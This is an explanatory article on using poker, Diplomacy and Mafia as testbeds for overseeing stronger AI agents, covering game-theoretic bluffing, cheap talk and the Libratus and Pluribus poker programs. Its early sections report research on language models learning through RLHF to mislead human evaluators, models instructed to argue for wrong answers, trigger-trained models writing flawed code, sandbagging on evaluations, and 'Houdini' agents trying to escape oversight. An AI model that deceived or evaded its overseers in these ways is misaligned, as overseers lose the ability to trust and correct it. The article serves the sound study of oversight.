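# Poker, Diplomacy and other games of hidden information as testbeds for overseeing strategic AI agents

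## Oversight experiments and games of hidden information

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is better than its supervisor at the task. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the goal as supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. The overseer is the person or model who must judge whether the stronger agent's conduct can be trusted, and the capability gap is the difference in skill between the two. A less skilled overseer often cannot check the agent's work by redoing it.

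Game theorists call poker, the board game Diplomacy and party games such as Mafia or Werewolf imperfect-information games because no player sees everything that matters. Players gain by concealing what they know and misleading the others. Some programs, including Libratus and Pluribus in poker, have beaten professionals. That makes the games candidates for an oversight testbed, a setting in which researchers can use a known truth to measure how well an overseer supervises a stronger agent.

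The problem already affects how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. If raters approve of wrong answers that look right, training rewards those answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect with two small open models and paid evaluators. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF with a reward model built for the reading task, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%, while the model's accuracy barely improved. The time limits made the evaluators' work harder, but people who rate outputs in practice usually work under limits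 too.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can't tell whether an oversight method worked if nobody can tell whether the agent's work is right. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem, called sandwiching. Experimenters choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. Experts then check the result. In Cotra's medical example, people without medical training try to get only sound advice from a language model that was trained on medical research along with much outdated and uninformed writing, and clinicians judge how well they did.

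Bowman and colleagues describe a research programme of this kind as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model, or how they use it, until they are convinced that it performs well, and the experts compare the result with what their own supervision would have achieved. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and run the inner loop again. They want a technique that works the first time the inner loop is run, because nobody could run the outer loop for a system that outperforms every expert.

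Their own experiment was a simplified version, with answer keys in place of the experts. Participants could only chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant. One group answered exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU, while the other answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question.

| Accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
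| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone, but the evidence is thin. Each task had five participants, and the researchers dropped one from each group for outperforming the model unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, unlike real overseers. The group's pooled answers to exam questions were wrong 19% of the time even when they carried maximum confidence.

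In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) later reanalysed the exam data and found that participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But the pattern also fits a cruder strategy of answering what they knew and otherwise taking the model's word, which can raise accuracy without anyone catching the model in an error. Researchers still use sandwiching. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software, where non-experts describe what they want in ordinary language and a coding model produces it.

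### Deception by instruction

The assistant in Bowman and colleagues' experiment made mistakes, but it had no evident reason to mislead anyone. Researchers who want an agent that does mislead usually rely on injected deception, meaning they instruct or train the agent to mislead. Native deception arises because the rules of the setting reward misleading others.

When experimenters build deception into a test, they most often use consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it before deciding. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the experimenters assigned each consultant an answer to defend, and ran every question once with the correct answer and once with an incorrect one. Debate, the main alternative, has two models argue for opposite answers, so one of them always defends a false answer.

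Recchia and colleagues point out that an even split between right and wrong answers gives an experiment equal statistical power on both, and that a judge who always defers to the model then scores badly. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, intend the split to simulate a worst case of RLHF, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Bowman and colleagues consider it useful to press a debater to make the best case for a wrong answer, because even a normally helpful model will then mislead skilfully.

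The method also has drawbacks. A model told to defend a wrong answer may do it badly, especially if its training rewarded truthful answers, so the judge may face a weaker deceiver than one that chose which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues concede that the even split between right and wrong answers probably makes consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat. When they let the consultant choose its answer, the judge was equally convinced by correct and incorrect choices. Instructing a model to lie also provides no evidence about when it would mislead without the instruction.

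Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is guessing.) The probe did no better than chance on the misleading outputs that ordinary RLHF had produced. The test covered only one probing method and one trigger-trained model, so it does not show whether probes in general transfer. It does mean that success at detecting deliberately trained deception is poor evidence of success at detecting deception that arises from ordinary training.

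Letting models choose their positions removes the instruction to deceive, but it may also remove the deceit. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem and another, the critic, decided freely whether to agree. For three of five pairings of models, the critic helped a weaker judge label the solutions more accurately. The proposer defends its own attempt, so a wrong solution is most likely an honest mistake. Roger argues in *Open consultancy*, a 2024 post, that free choice can work with an untrustworthy model if training pushes the model to be as convincing as possible. Such training creates an incentive to deceive, which the rules of a hidden-information game already provide.

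### The rules of three games

Heads-up poker is played between two players, usually as Texas hold'em. Each player gets two cards face down, and both put in a forced bet so that there is something to win. Five shared cards are then dealt face up in stages of three, one and one, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each stage. A player may fold and give up the pot, match the other's bet, or raise it. In the no-limit version, a player can raise by any amount up to all of their chips. If neither folds, both show their cards and the best five-card hand wins. Each player's two cards are hidden from the opponent, and the undealt cards are hidden from both. A player who folds normally never sees the other's cards, so a player can win the pot with a large bet on a weak hand and never have to show it.

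In Diplomacy, seven players command the European powers on the eve of the First World War, and the first to control 18 of the 34 regions known as supply centres wins. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended region needs support from another unit, often one belonging to another player. Before each move the players negotiate about anything they like, in private if they wish. Everyone then submits written orders, which take effect simultaneously, and no rule binds players to their promises. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) stresses that alliances are necessary but bound to collapse, since only an individual can win. Players can see all the pieces, but not other players' private negotiations or the orders they are about to submit.

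Mafia is a hidden-role game, in which a secret minority works against the majority. Werewolf is the same game under another name, and the video game Among Us is a relative. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play a version with five villagers and one Mafia member. Each night the Mafia member secretly eliminates a player. Each day the remaining players talk and then vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia member, and the Mafia member wins once only one villager is left. Only the villagers have to guess who has which role, because a lone Mafia member can work out that everyone else is a villager.

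### Bluffs, lies and broken commitments

Players can mislead each other in several ways in these games, and a method that catches one may miss another. A bluff is an action that implies a stronger position than the player holds. For example, a poker player who has missed every draw may bet the whole stack on the last round, hoping that a better hand will fold. The player has asserted nothing, so a detector of false statements would miss the bluff.

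A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false but wants the listener to believe. Wongkamjan and colleagues give the example of a Diplomacy player who deliberately attacks a partner and then claims to have mistyped the order.

Wongkamjan and colleagues count a commitment as broken if player *i* tells player *j* that it will take action *a*, but *a* is not in the set of orders that *i* finally submits. For example, if Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then sees a threat from France and moves to Denmark without telling England, it has broken its commitment, even though it meant what it said. The definition requires only the messages and the orders, so a computer can apply it at scale, but it cannot distinguish treachery from a change of plan.

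*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in another in order to achieve some outcome. Its examples include an AI system that deliberately does badly on an evaluation because it reasons that a poor score will get it deployed. A bluff can also qualify, if the player makes it because of what the opponent will infer and would act differently against a different opponent. A stick insect's camouflage does not qualify, because the insect looks like a twig whoever is watching. Strategic deception does not require lying. According to Wongkamjan and colleagues, some top Diplomacy players deceive on purpose without ever saying anything untrue.

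### Four requirements for a testbed

The shortcomings of the existing experiments suggest what a game would have to supply.

1. A real capability gap. The agent must be measurably better at the task than its overseer. Bowman and colleagues had to discard two of their ten participants to preserve the gap. A match against professionals can establish it directly.
2. Deception that pays without instruction. The agent should mislead because doing so helps it to win. Poker meets this requirement through its betting rules. Hidden-role games are less clear, because the role itself calls for concealment, and researchers dispute whether a language model in such a role is deceiving or acting a part.
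3. A recorded truth. Cards, roles and orders all sit in the game's log. Intentions usually do not, and the difference between a lie and a change of plan depends on them. To get closer, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked human players to enter their planned moves before negotiating and to mark their own deceptive messages. For Cicero, the Diplomacy program that Meta built, they could read the planned moves from which it generated its messages.
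4. A measurable success for the overseer. The experiment must yield a score for how well the overseer did.

Engels and colleagues show how to obtain such a score. They cast every model both as a "Guard", who oversees, and as a "Houdini", who tries to escape oversight, and they record how often each Guard beats each Houdini. From these win rates they fit Elo ratings, the scale that chess uses. A Guard rated *G* beats a Houdini rated *H* with probability

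1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

so a Guard 400 points behind should win about one game in eleven.

However, a win rate has to be compared with a baseline. Suppose a game of Mafia with five villagers and one Mafia member opens with a night, and each vote removes a player at random. The villagers catch the Mafia member on the first day with probability 1/5 and, if they miss, on the second with probability 1/3. They win 7 games in 15 by chance, so a villager win rate near 47% would not be evidence of oversight.

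### Three positions for the overseer

Even a game that meets all four requirements may test something other than oversight, depending on the overseer's role. The overseer can be an opponent at the table, an outside observer who studies the play, or a principal, someone who delegates work to the agent and relies on its reports.

In ordinary uses of AI, the overseer is a principal. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the typical case as a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which is also how consultancy is structured. Under the paper's protocol, the person may accept the answer only on the basis of checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false claim. A poker opponent has no such checks and isn't entitled to an honest account, since the rules allow bluffing and both players expect it.

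An analyst with the full log of a poker match can see both hands, which neither player could during play, and can pick out every bluff. But the agent aimed those bluffs at its opponent and gained nothing from misleading the analyst. The analyst's success is evidence that deception can be found in a record, which is useful for auditing. It is much weaker evidence that an auditor could catch an agent that knows about the auditor and benefits from fooling them.

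A game tests oversight directly only when the agent may mislead the overseer. Villagers in Mafia come fairly close, since they must decide whom to trust and lose if they decide wrongly, although they know from the start that one player is working against them. A Diplomacy player who bases a season's orders on an ally's promise comes closer, because the ally may be sincere. Standard poker has no principal, but an experimenter could add a backer who puts up the money and learns how the session went only from the player's account. The backer has to decide whether that particular account is true. The opponent at the table has an easier task, because they can limit their losses to bluffs by calling often enough, without knowing which bets are bluffs.

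## Why optimal play includes bluffing, and what an overseer can compute

Game theorists can calculate how often a poker player should bluff, at least in versions of the game small enough to solve. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analysed one in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In von Neumann's model, which *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks* (2024) restates, each player gets a random number between 0 and 1 instead of a hand. Norman explains in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* that the first player should bet with high or low numbers and check (decline to bet) with those in between. The bets with low numbers are bluffs. A player who bet only with strong hands would win little with them, because opponents would learn to fold.

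### A three-card game

Harold Kuhn published an even smaller version in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* in 1950. It uses three cards, which later writers usually label jack, queen and king (J, Q and K). Each of the two players puts an ante of one chip into the pot and takes one card. The first player may check or bet one more chip. If the first player bets, the second either folds and loses the ante, or calls by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins the pot. If both players check, the higher card wins the antes. If the first player checks and the second bets, the first must fold or call.

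An information set is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart on their turn. For example, a second player who holds Q and faces a bet does not know whether the first player has J or K, so they must follow the same plan in both cases. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, six for each player.

A pure strategy fixes one action for every information set. A mixed strategy, as Nash defines it in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), assigns probabilities to pure strategies. In poker it is simpler to list the probability of each action at each information set, and AI researchers call this list a policy. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium.

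In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's winnings are the other's losses, and the first player's average result is the same in every equilibrium. This result is the value of the game, *v*. Let *u*(*s*, *t*) be the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy *s* and the second uses *t*. The exploitability of *s* is then

*v* − min over *t* of *u*(*s*, *t*),

or the amount by which *s* falls short of the value against the opponent best adapted to beat it. It is zero for an equilibrium strategy and positive for any other.

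### Solving Kuhn poker

Some decisions are easy. Nobody should call with J, which always loses, or fold K, which always wins. A player with Q gains nothing by betting, because an opponent with J will fold and one with K will call. The second player should bet with K after a check.

The remaining questions are how often each player should bluff with J and call with Q, and how often the first player should open with a bet when holding K. In *The Endgame in Poker*, Ferguson and Ferguson solve such problems with what they call the indifference principle. If the opponent mixes two actions in equilibrium, the player's probabilities must make both actions equally good for the opponent. Kuhn poker requires four such calculations.

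1. Suppose the first player bets J with probability *a* and K with probability *k*. For a second player with Q, the chance that a bet is a bluff is *a*/(*a* + *k*). Folding loses 1 chip, while calling wins 2 against J and loses 2 against K. The two are equal when the chance of a bluff is 1/4, so *k* = 3*a*. Since *k* cannot exceed 1, *a* lies between 0 and 1/3.
2. A first player who checks J loses 1. If the second player calls with Q with probability *c*, a bluff with J loses 2 against K and averages 1 − 3*c* against Q. The bluff also loses 1 overall when *c* = 1/3.
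3. After a check, the second player always bets K. A first player with Q is indifferent to calling if the chance of a bluff is again 1/4, so the second player should bluff with J one time in three.
4. The first player must call with Q often enough to make that bluff no better than a check, and the required probability is *a* + 1/3.

The full solution is as follows.

| Probability of betting or calling | J | Q | K |
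|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens with a bet | *a* | 0 | 3*a* |
| First player checks, then calls a bet | 0 | *a* + 1/3 | 1 |
| Second player bets after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player calls an opening bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The value is the first player's average result over the six possible deals. When the first player has J and the second has Q, for instance, a bluff wins 1 chip two-thirds of the time and loses 2 otherwise, so it averages zero. A check loses 1. The first player checks with probability 1 − *a*, so the average result for this deal is −1 + *a*.

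| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| J | Q | −1 + *a* |
| J | K | −1 − *a* |
| Q | J | 2/3 + *a* |
| Q | K | −4/3 − *a* |
| K | J | 4/3 − *a* |
| K | Q | 1 + *a* |

The *a* terms cancel and the six results add up to −1/3, so the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. Kuhn attributes this disadvantage to having to act first.

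*AlphaExploitem* (2026), a paper on programs that learn to exploit weak play, uses *a* = 1/3 as its reference strategy. The first player then bets with every K and with one J in three. If the second player holds Q and faces a bet, K is three times as likely as J, so the probability of a bluff is 1/4. Calling yields an average of (1/4 × 2) − (3/4 × 2) = −1, the same as folding, so even perfect knowledge of the first player's strategy does not help the second player decide whether to call.

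At the other extreme, *a* = 0, the first player never opens with a bet and so never bluffs, but checks every K to disguise it. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) counts this trap, called slow-playing, as deceptive behaviour alongside bluffing, and an overseer who counted only bluffs would miss it. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which includes bluffing with J a third of the time.

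### Bluffing with other bets

The calculation extends to a bet of size *B* into a pot of size *P*. Suppose the bettor has either a certain winner or a certain loser, and the opponent cannot tell which. Folding gains the opponent nothing further. Calling wins *P* + *B* against a bluff and loses *B* otherwise. If bluffs make up a share *q* of the bets, the opponent is indifferent when *q*(*P* + *B*) = (1 − *q*)*B*, so

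*q* = *B*/(*P* + 2*B*).

In Kuhn poker *P* is 2 and *B* is 1, and the share is 1/4. The opponent should call with probability *P*/(*P* + *B*), so that bluffing gains the bettor nothing on average.

| Size of bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often the opponent calls |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| The pot | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Twice the pot | 2/5 | 1/3 |

The share of bets that are bluffs differs from the share of losing hands that a player should bluff with. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the example of a player who has the winning hand a quarter of the time and can bet the size of the pot. This player should bluff with one in six losing hands. Out of 24 hands, the player would bet with all 6 winners and 3 of the 18 losers, so one-third of the bets are bluffs, as in the table.

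A player can bluff at the right rate without randomising. In von Neumann's model with a pot-sized bet, the first player always bets the best two-ninths of hands and the worst ninth. A third of the bets are bluffs, and the opponent cannot pick them out because the hands are hidden. Norman shows that this solution fails if the first player can choose among many bet sizes, and gives another in which the player randomises with low hands.

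The formula applies only to the last round of betting. Ferguson and Ferguson also solve a game with two rounds of pot-sized bets. In the first round, the player should bet with five losing hands for every four winning ones, then give up on three-fifths of those losing hands if the opponent calls. An overseer who expected bluffs to make up a third of first-round bets would wrongly conclude that the player bluffs too much.

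Small changes to the stakes also affect whether players should bluff. Kuhn found that the first player should never open with a bluff once the bet is larger than the ante, and that neither player needs to bluff once the bet reaches twice the ante.

### Judging one bluff, many hands or the whole policy

An overseer who sees a player bet with J cannot tell whether the bluff was sound, because a player who follows the equilibrium will sometimes make that bet, and so will a player who bluffs with every J. Even an overseer who knows how often the player bluffs with J also needs the rates for K and Q. Bluffing with one J in five is correct if the player also bets with three K's in five and calls with Q 8 times in 15, because all three rates then match *a* = 1/5. With other rates for K and Q, an opponent could exploit the player.

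Match results can hide such errors completely. Suppose the first player follows the *a* = 1/3 strategy but never bluffs with J. Against an equilibrium opponent they still lose only 1/18 of a chip per hand, because bluffing with J and checking it are equally good. The same is true if they bluff with every J, so a match against this opponent would reveal neither mistake, however long it lasted. An opponent who adapts can exploit both. If the first player never bluffs, the opponent can fold every Q to a bet, which doubles the loss to 1/9, so the exploitability is 1/18. If the first player bluffs with every J, the best reply is to call with every Q. The loss is then 5/18 and the exploitability is 2/9, four times as high as for never bluffing.

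An overseer who sees the cards can estimate a player's bluffing rate over many hands, but the estimate converges slowly. If a quarter of the player's bets are bluffs, an estimate from 100 bets has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Reducing that to one point takes roughly 7,200 bets.

The sample also has to include hands that ended in a fold. In Kuhn poker at *a* = 1/3, bluffs make up 1/4 of the first player's opening bets but 4/7 of the bets that the second player calls. The share is higher among called bets because the second player always calls with K, and a bet against K can only be a bluff with J. An overseer who saw only the cards shown at the end of a hand would conclude that an equilibrium player bluffs more than twice as often as they do.

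An overseer who has the policy itself does not need a sample of hands. In Kuhn poker, they can read off the betting probabilities for J and K and calculate the exact share of bluffs. They can also calculate the best reply to the policy and, from that, its exploitability, as researchers have done for full-size poker programs. A language model does not come with a table of these probabilities, but researchers could estimate one for Kuhn poker by giving the model each of the twelve situations many times. This assumes that the model plays the same way in a test as in a real match.

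Even an exact answer shows only whether an opponent could profit from the agent's bluffing, not whether the agent intends to deceive anyone. Departing from equilibrium can also be the right choice. For example, if the second player folds Q too often, the first player does best to bluff with every J. The overseer would need to know what the agent believed about its opponent to tell this from a mistake.

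### Several players

Equilibrium play guarantees a minimum average result in two-player zero-sum games because whatever one player wins, the other loses. When both play equilibrium strategies, the opponent cannot gain by changing strategy, so no change can lower the player's average result. In Kuhn poker, an equilibrium player averages at least −1/18 when going first and at least +1/18 when going second, and therefore cannot lose in the long run if the players take turns going first. Bad luck can still make them lose over any particular stretch of hands.

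With three players, an opponent who changes strategy may gain nothing and still shift chips from the equilibrium player to the other opponent. The two opponents can also change strategy together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern give a simple game in which each of three players secretly names one of the other two. If two name each other, the third pays them a chip to share. Naming someone at random is an equilibrium strategy, and each player averages zero when all three use it. But if two players agree in advance to name each other, the third loses a chip every round, whoever they name.

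Poker with several players has the same weakness. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) notes that game theorists have found an infinite family of equilibria for three-player Kuhn poker, which adds a fourth card. Within this family, the second player can shift winnings between the other two without reducing their own. Equilibrium strategies can still work well in practice, as that paper's title suggests, but the result depends on how the other players play.

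Players may also choose strategies from different equilibria. Nash showed that this does no harm in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy for one player is in equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. In other games, it can hurt both players badly. In one of Nash's examples, two players choose between two options, and each gets 1 if their choices match and loses 10 if they differ. Both matching pairs are equilibria, so each player can choose an equilibrium strategy and still lose 10.

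In a game with several players, an overseer can therefore check whether an agent's strategy belongs to some equilibrium, but learns little from this about how safe the strategy is. The check itself is also demanding. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) describes finding equilibria by hand as difficult even in three-player Kuhn poker. *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) analyzes a closely related game that has three separate equilibria at some pot sizes.

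### Talk that costs nothing

Nash's theory assumes that players act independently, without communicating or forming coalitions, but Diplomacy consists largely of doing both. Sending a message in Diplomacy uses up no resources and commits the sender to nothing, which economists call cheap talk.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Wolitzky's lecture notes (2024) include an easily solved version. The sender learns a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants the action to equal this number, while the sender wants it to be higher by an amount *b*.

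Let *b* be 0.1. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would add 0.1 to every number, so exact reports cannot be credible. The most informative equilibrium has only two messages, which amount to "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The receiver responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A sender who learns that the number is exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no sender on either side of 0.3 gains by sending the wrong message. As *b* grows, the messages carry less information, and at *b* = 1/4 and above they carry none. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist.

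Every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores all messages, so the sender has no reason to make them informative. Wolitzky notes that in a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives each player the same expected payoff as babbling. Information that helped the receiver would hurt the sender, so the sender would send a different message. In equilibrium, a poker player's remarks to a single opponent therefore don't change either player's expected payoff, and an overseer can analyse the bets alone.

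Diplomacy players, by contrast, need allies, so an honest message can help both sender and receiver until one of them does better by breaking the agreement. The same promise can be informative in one equilibrium and worthless in another, so Diplomacy has no single correct rate of false promises comparable to poker's *B*/(*P* + 2*B*). That formula depends on the chips a bluffer loses when the opponent calls, and the rules of Diplomacy impose no such penalty for lying.

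Lying can still hurt a player in practice, since one who is caught may find no allies the following season. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to games in which players can withhold information but cannot lie. A model with lying costs might fit Diplomacy better, but an overseer would have to estimate those costs from how the other players react, because the rules do not specify them.

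Without a computed standard, researchers have to interpret what agents do and say. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, tested 11 language models in 24 games whose players have partly shared interests. They warn that an agent may cooperate for several rounds only to exploit the trust it has built, and that anyone looking only at its cooperation rate would mistake this for goodwill. They therefore also had another language model score each agent's messages and stated reasons. These scores can reveal opportunism that the moves alone would hide, but they depend on how the judging model interprets the text and on whether the agent's stated reasons are its real ones.

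## Poker matches between superhuman programs and professionals

Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, few enough to solve by hand. The version of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em used in computer competitions has about 10^161 decision points, too many for any computer to visit them all. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University nevertheless built two programs that beat professionals at full-size poker. Libratus, described in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), beat four specialists at the two-player game. Pluribus, described in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), beat professionals at tables of six.

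Neither program learned from human play. Each developed a strategy by playing against itself and refined it with further calculation during the match.

### Learning from regret

Both programs use versions of counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007. The program starts by choosing every action at random and then repeats four steps.

1. It simulates a hand, using its current strategy for every player.
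2. It picks one player and works out what each available action would have earned at each of that player's decisions.
3. It updates a running total, called the regret, for each of those actions.
4. It sets new probabilities, which favour the actions with the highest regret.

The pseudocode in Brown and Sandholm's *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) gives the update in step 3. For an action *x* at an information set *I*, it is

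*R*(*I*, *x*) ← *R*(*I*, *x*) + *v*(*x*) − *v*,

where *v*(*x*) is the result of choosing *x* and *v* is the average result of the current strategy at that point. An action's regret therefore grows when the action would have done better than the current mixture. In step 4, the program chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret and drops any action whose regret is negative. If no action has positive regret, it chooses among them all at random.

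Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds J while both players still act at random. A bet wins 1 chip if the opponent folds and loses 2 if the opponent calls, so it averages −0.5. A check averages −1.25, partly because the first player then calls half of the opponent's bets with a losing card. The current strategy bets and checks equally often, so it averages −0.875. The regret for betting rises by 0.375 and the regret for checking falls by the same amount, so on the next iteration the program always bets with J. But as the second player learns to call more often with K, bluffs lose more and the regret for betting falls again.

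The strategy can swing back and forth like this for a long time. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategy across all iterations still approaches an equilibrium. This guarantee does not extend to games with more players, where an equilibrium strategy offers less protection anyway. Brown and Sandholm therefore set a practical goal for Pluribus of consistently beating elite professionals.

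### A coarse plan and a finer search

Both programs simplify the game to make it small enough to work with. They consider only some bet sizes, since a bet of $101 calls for much the same play as a bet of $100, and they treat similar hands as identical. For the last betting round, Libratus sorts 2.4 billion combinations of cards into 1.25 million groups. Regret minimisation on the simplified game then produces a strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint. The blueprint for Pluribus took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, and Brown and Sandholm estimate the cost at $144.

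The blueprint is detailed in the early rounds and crude in the later ones, so the programs recalculate as a hand goes on. From the third betting round at the latest, Libratus solves the rest of the hand again without grouping any cards. If the opponent then bets an amount that isn't in the blueprint, Libratus solves the rest of the hand again with that bet included.

Looking ahead is harder in poker than in chess, because the value of a position depends on the players' strategies as well as on the cards. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. If a program assumes its opponent chooses at random, always playing rock looks as good as any other plan, but a real opponent can switch to paper. Libratus mostly avoids this mistake by letting a simulated opponent choose, for each possible hand, between playing on against the new strategy and taking what that hand was worth against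 the blueprint, so the new strategy has to work against every hand the opponent might have.

Brown and Sandholm tested the safeguard on simplified versions of poker, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. They measured it in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, abbreviated mbb. In one version, searching without the safeguard raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb, while searching with it lowered exploitability to 10 mbb.

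With six players, solving every hand to the end would take too long, so Pluribus often searches only part of the way ahead. Where the search stops, each remaining player can choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint itself and three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. A plan that works against only one of these scores badly. Pluribus also works out how it would act with every hand it could hold, balances its actions across all of them, and then looks up the action for its actual cards.

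A third program, DeepStack, came out at about the same time as Libratus. Moravčík and colleagues designed it to recalculate during a hand in a similar way, using a neural network to estimate the value of positions further ahead. According to Brown and Sandholm, who were building a rival program, DeepStack beat professionals online, but those players did not specialise in the heads-up game.

### Repairs overnight

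In the first two betting rounds, Libratus usually followed its blueprint and rounded an unfamiliar bet to the nearest size in it. Rounding causes small errors, and an opponent who finds a bet size far from any in the blueprint can exploit the error repeatedly. To reduce these errors, a third component of Libratus selected three bet sizes after each day of the match, based on how often the professionals had used them in the first round and how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint. It computed responses to them overnight and added those that were ready by morning.

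The program used the players' bets only to decide which parts of the blueprint to fill in, and the new parts were meant to hold up against any opponent. It did not model the players or try to exploit their habits.

### The matches

Professionals were still ahead in 2015, when a program called Claudico lost to four of them by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (90 mbb per hand) over 80,000 hands. Professionals consider that a huge margin, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) notes that it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

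Libratus played four specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em in January 2017. They played 120,000 hands over 20 days for a prize fund of $200,000. Libratus won by 147 mbb per hand and finished ahead of each of the four.

Pluribus played in two formats. In one, a single copy played against five professionals from a pool of 13, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies. The copies could not collude against the human, because Pluribus has no information about who its opponents are and does not adapt to them.

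| Match | Hands | Program's margin (mbb per hand) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus against one professional at a time | 120,000 | 147 | 0.0002 |
| One Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | 47.7 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional | 10,000 | 32.7 | 0.014 |

The margins are not directly comparable because good players at a six-player table fold most of their hands early. In the Science News article *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*, Brown said that elite professionals aspire to beat weaker players by about as much as Pluribus won.

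The evidence for Libratus is much stronger than for Pluribus. The professionals played 13 more hands against Pluribus than the planned 10,000, and Brown and Sandholm left these out of the analysis. Including them would have raised Pluribus's margin by 7%, from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb per hand. The evidence about individual professionals is weaker still. Elias lost 40 mbb per hand and Ferguson 25, but the standard error of the difference is about 30, so the match doesn't show which of them played better.

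### Taking luck out of the score

Pluribus's positive margin against the five professionals comes from AIVAT, a scoring method that Burch and colleagues designed to remove much of the luck. Kim and Sandholm (2026) point out in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that Pluribus actually finished behind in chips.

Kuhn poker shows how such an adjustment works. In the equilibrium with *a* = 1/3, the first player averages 7/6 of a chip with K, −1/3 with Q and −1 with J, for an overall average of −1/18. Suppose this player gets K and wins 2 chips. Getting K is worth 7/6 + 1/18 = 11/9 more than an average deal, so the adjusted score is 2 − 11/9 = 7/9. If the player gets J and loses 1 chip, the adjusted score is −1/18, the average for the game.

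AIVAT applies the same correction to the program's random choices. The scorer knows how likely the program was to take each action, and can subtract the estimated advantage of the one it took. AIVAT also averages over the other hands the program could have held while acting the same way. It cannot correct for the professionals' choices, since nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

Burch and colleagues prove that the corrections average to zero even if the estimates behind them are poor. Poor estimates make the score noisier but do not favour either side, and a player can't raise their expected score by playing to suit the method.

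The supplement for Pluribus reports a standard error of 25.0 mbb over 10,000 hands, after adjustment with AIVAT. Multiplying by the square root of 10,000 gives a standard deviation of 2,500 mbb, or 2.5 big blinds, for a single adjusted hand. Brown and Sandholm say AIVAT reduced the variance by a factor of about nine, so without it the standard deviation would be about three times as large, or 7.5 big blinds.

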